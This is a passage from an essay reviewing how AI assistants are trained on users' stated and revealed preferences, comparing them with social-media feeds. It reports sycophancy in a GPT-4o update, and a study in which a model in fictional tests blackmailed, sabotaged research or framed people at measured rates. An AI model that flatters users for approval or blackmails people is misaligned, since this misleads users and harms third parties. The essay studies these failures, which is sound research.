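flattering = 0.70w + 0.45(1 − w) = 0.45 + 0.25w

The flattering answer gains 10 points of approval now and loses 20 later, so it wins only if immediate approval counts more than twice as much as later approval. This happens when w exceeds 2/3, the value at which the two answers tie (0.20 = 0.30w).

A developer could cross that threshold by accident. If only 39% of conversations got a second rating, as in the browser-extension trial, and the developer pooled all the ratings, w would be 100/139, or 0.72, and the flattering answer would win 63% to 61%. The developer can avoid this by averaging the first and second ratings separately and then choosing the weight deliberately.

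Later approval can also be too high, because users may never see what a frank answer would have done. If 60% of users still approved of the flattering answer after a month, rather than 45%, the threshold would fall to 1/3, and the flattering answer would score higher than the frank one even with equal weights.

The experiment with shopping assistants was more encouraging. The misleading assistant's ratings were 0.05 points higher before buyers saw the outcome and 1.06 points lower afterwards, so it would rate higher overall only if w, the weight on the earlier ratings, were above about 0.95. Even a small weight on later ratings is enough to put the misleading assistant behind when buyers learn the truth as clearly as they do with a television.

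### Where assistants differ from feeds

A feed can show only what somebody has already posted, while an assistant writes its own answers. This difference matters most when predictions of users' survey answers are poor. Such predictions can still improve a feed that has thousands of posts to choose from. Training an assistant to score well on them is riskier, because training reinforces any text that scores high, including text that exploits the predictor's mistakes. The feed results therefore support using predicted ratings to choose between finished answers more than they support training on the ratings.

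Assistants also have no equivalent of date order. Researchers can turn off a feed's ranking and see what changes, but hardly anyone would use a language model as an assistant if it hadn't been fine-tuned. Developers can compare two sets of training signals or keep some users on an older model, but they can't easily measure how preference fine-tuning as a whole affects ordinary users.

Developers can check many of an assistant's answers without asking anyone, for example by running a program's tests or redoing a sum. They cannot check in this way whether a friend's holiday photo belongs at the top of a feed. For checkable tasks, developers need users' preferences mainly for matters such as length and tone. The feed results are therefore most relevant to personal advice, companionship and opinions on people's work, where flattery is also hard to catch.

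Much of the training data for assistants comes from paid raters, whose choices are neither users' stated preferences nor their revealed ones. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that raters usually judge whether an answer meets a standard such as helpfulness or truthfulness, rather than saying what they would want for themselves. Raters have less reason to be swayed by praise for a business plan that isn't theirs, but they also never find out whether the business failed.

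Raters also have to decide which standard matters more when two conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls their freedom to choose "alignment discretion". If a worried patient asks about a test result, one rater may pick the franker answer and another the more soothing one, even though both follow the same written principles.

A feed usually predicts what each user will do, so one person's taste for angry posts mostly affects that person's feed. The standard reward model combines many people's choices into one score, and everyone gets the assistant trained on that score. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) argues that a single score hides disagreements, for example about how humanlike an assistant should be, and suggests tailoring answers to different users.

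Tailoring could bring back the problem with follow lists on X, because an assistant's memory may partly reflect the effects of its own earlier answers. If the memory records that a user responds well to encouragement, the assistant will encourage them more, and they may come to expect it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that people partly form their preferences while using a system, so satisfying those preferences doesn't show whether the system respected or shaped them.

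There is still little evidence on memory. In the four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots, giving the chatbot a memory didn't change how people rated it. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that personalised models matched users more closely emotionally, while the effect on the models' independence of judgement depended on the role they were playing. A developer could learn more by letting memories build up for a few months, then turning them off for a random half of users and seeing whether those users still asked for the same things.

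Assistants and feeds also affect other people differently. A feed's effects spread from user to user, whereas a conversation with an assistant is usually private. But if the assistant tells a user that a quarrel was entirely their sister's fault, some of the harm falls on the sister, who can't rate the response. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) argues that there must be limits on what users can get an assistant to do to others. Developers can't set those limits using only users' stated or revealed preferences.

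### Using rare feedback to interpret common behaviour

Developers can use a small amount of explicit feedback to interpret a large amount of ambiguous behaviour. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) did this in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*. They studied Twitter notifications, such as one announcing that several accounts had liked a tweet, which had a button marked "See less often". They assumed that nobody presses this button on a notification they value. They called the button an *anchor* because it links users' other behaviour to a definition of value.

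For example, suppose that users press "See less often" 2% of the time after clicking on an unwanted notification. If they press it on 0.7% of all the notifications they click, then 0.7/2 = 35% of the clicked notifications were unwanted and 65% were wanted, and nobody had to decide in advance how much a click is worth.

The 2% is hard to find because nobody can directly observe which notifications were unwanted. The researchers estimated it by comparing notifications that Twitter sent at random with ones its algorithm chose. They made the strong assumption that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the algorithm's.

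Using three days of data from millions of users, the researchers estimated that people valued 65% of the notifications they clicked, 77% of those whose video they watched and 93% of those they replied to. An earlier version of the model did not account for people often clicking on something before deciding they want less of it. As a result, its estimate for clicks was only 32%, below the 50% the researchers had assumed for notifications in general, which made clicking look like a sign of dislike.

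The 93% for replies is hard to believe as a general rule. On X in 2024, the posts people replied to barely matched their values. Someone who enjoys an argument, or can't resist one, may reply angrily without asking to see fewer such posts, and the anchor would then count the post as valued. Milli, Belli and Hardt checked only whether their estimates looked plausible, and say that a company should also compare them with surveys and watch whether users complain or leave. They also warn against using likes as the anchor, since people sometimes like a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation. People sometimes use hearts on Meta's assistant to end a conversation too.

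Milli and colleagues' later survey about individual tweets was partly a test of the idea behind such methods, that what people do differs from what they want on reflection. Users were less keen on the algorithm's choices only among political tweets, so an anchor may be worth using mainly for certain topics.

For an assistant, a rating given after the user has seen how the answer worked out would be a better anchor than a thumbs-down, which people rarely give to an answer that flatters them. A developer could collect a few thousand of these delayed ratings and learn which immediate reactions tend to go with high or low ones. Perhaps copying an answer and never asking the question again predicts later approval better than a thumbs-up does. Even a small number of delayed ratings would then be useful for training, but the method would still depend on who replied and whether they could judge the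 outcome.

### Users' instructions and developers' principles

Users can also state what they want in advance. Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues (2026) propose in *Improving social media for democratic discourse* that people should be able to instruct their feeds in plain language, so that feeds reflect their conscious goals as well as their habits. Assistants already accept custom instructions and should be able to follow them more easily than feeds can, because the model can read "don't praise my drafts" directly, while a feed has to turn the sentence into ranking rules.

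The weaknesses found with self-written feeds probably also apply to the instructions users write for assistants. Few people change their settings, and those who do often leave out things they care about. For example, a user who believes the assistant is already honest has no reason to ask for honesty. Instructions are good evidence of what the person who wrote them wants, but a developer can't learn from them how to treat everyone else.

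An instruction may also fit only the situation the user had in mind. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people reading advice chose an AI adviser that shared their reasoning more often than one that shared their decisions. The preference disappeared when they considered the same advisers for roles with more autonomy. The tasks also differed, so autonomy may not be the whole explanation. But someone who wants an assistant to debate holiday plans, for example, may not want a debate when it books the flights.

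Developers can instead train an assistant on a written description of how it should behave. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, calls its description a constitution. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of training on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. They used fictional situations in which the model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

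| Training data | How often the model misbehaved |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Examples of refusing in similar situations | 15% |
| Similar refusals with fuller ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas, rewritten to fit the constitution | About 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting | 19% |

In the advice examples, the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave an opinion. These examples worked best, even though this made them the least like the test. The researchers conclude that explaining why an action is right can teach a model more than examples of the action alone.

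They also tried choosing the refusals with the preference model from Claude's ordinary training, which scores answers much like a reward model. This worked even worse than the method that reached 15%, probably because the preference model was unreliable in such situations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues predict this kind of failure, arguing that models trained on ratings from one context are unlikely to be reliable in another.

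These results show that written principles can change what a model does, but not that they make users better off, because the tests measured blackmail and similar acts, and flattery is much subtler. Anthropic also both wrote the principles and ran the tests. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods don't replace good rewards in later training, and that developers still need a way to keep those rewards consistent with the constitution.

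OpenAI's experience suggests that this last problem is serious. The company already had written principles, and a reward for following them, when it trained the flattering GPT-4o update. Principles have an advantage over ratings because users who enjoy praise can't vote them down, but this advantage disappears if a developer gives enough weight to a reward for thumbs-ups.

### Whether preferences are the right target

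Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers start from the wrong question when they ask which preferences to satisfy. People build their preferences out of values, reasons and social norms, and may revise them when any of these change. Preferences are therefore useful evidence of what matters to someone, but a poor final goal. The researchers accept ratings as a target for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people can usually say how they weigh cost against comfort.

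They propose that a general assistant should instead aim to meet the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits that it is unsure what the user wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the user understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It puts the user's values ahead of an immediate request when the two conflict, and it tries to dissuade someone who wants to hurt another person in anger. By these standards, an assistant fails if it calls a business plan brilliant when the plan leaves out the rent, no matter how many people click thumbs-up.

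Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that much current training already works this way, though it isn't described in those terms, because raters apply standards such as helpfulness. If they are right, the choice between stated and revealed preferences matters less than it first appears, since either can be evidence of whether an assistant meets the standard. A developer should use whichever is more accurate for the quality in question.

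Someone has to decide what a good assistant would do, and a company that ignores users' choices in favor of that standard may just be imposing its own taste. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) describes unjustified paternalism as limiting people, without adequate justification, to the options someone else thinks best for them. A similar objection applies to feeds that researchers design to reduce polarization, but an assistant can steer people more subtly because it writes the advice itself.

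Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their moral disagreements, and that this doesn't require settling which morality is true. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) derives principles for AI from people's reasons and values, and applies a similar test of whether a set of principles would be acceptable to everyone under its authority.

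Zhi-Xuan and colleagues largely accept this demand. They want the people affected to negotiate the standards, and they say each person should get a justification they couldn't reasonably reject. If people can't agree, they could use different assistants, as long as this does little harm to others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also allow developers to rely on what people *would* agree to. This is practical but risky, because a company can easily persuade itself that its users would agree.

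A company may also need acceptance for more practical reasons. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) cites social media as a case where people found a service useful but didn't accept the company's authority over it, and argues that this leads to political backlash. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) considers whether developers can coerce users through rules the users don't endorse, and says the answer depends partly on background conditions. One is presumably whether users can easily switch to another assistant.

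*Positive Alignment* (2026) leaves open when an assistant may resist a user's stated wishes for their longer-term good. One way to approach the question is to give users the relevant facts and see whether their wishes change. Someone who learns that an assistant praises almost every business plan may stop wanting its praise, as some people did when they compared GPT-4o's answers. Overriding their earlier thumbs-up is then easy to justify, because they gave it under a false impression.

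Other users will know all this and still want a warm, encouraging assistant. Their preference deserves much more weight, as does the preference of someone who has thought carefully about politics and wants fewer posts from the other party. A developer who overrides the preference for warmth should be able to give a reason those users could accept, such as the interests of the sister who isn't in the conversation.
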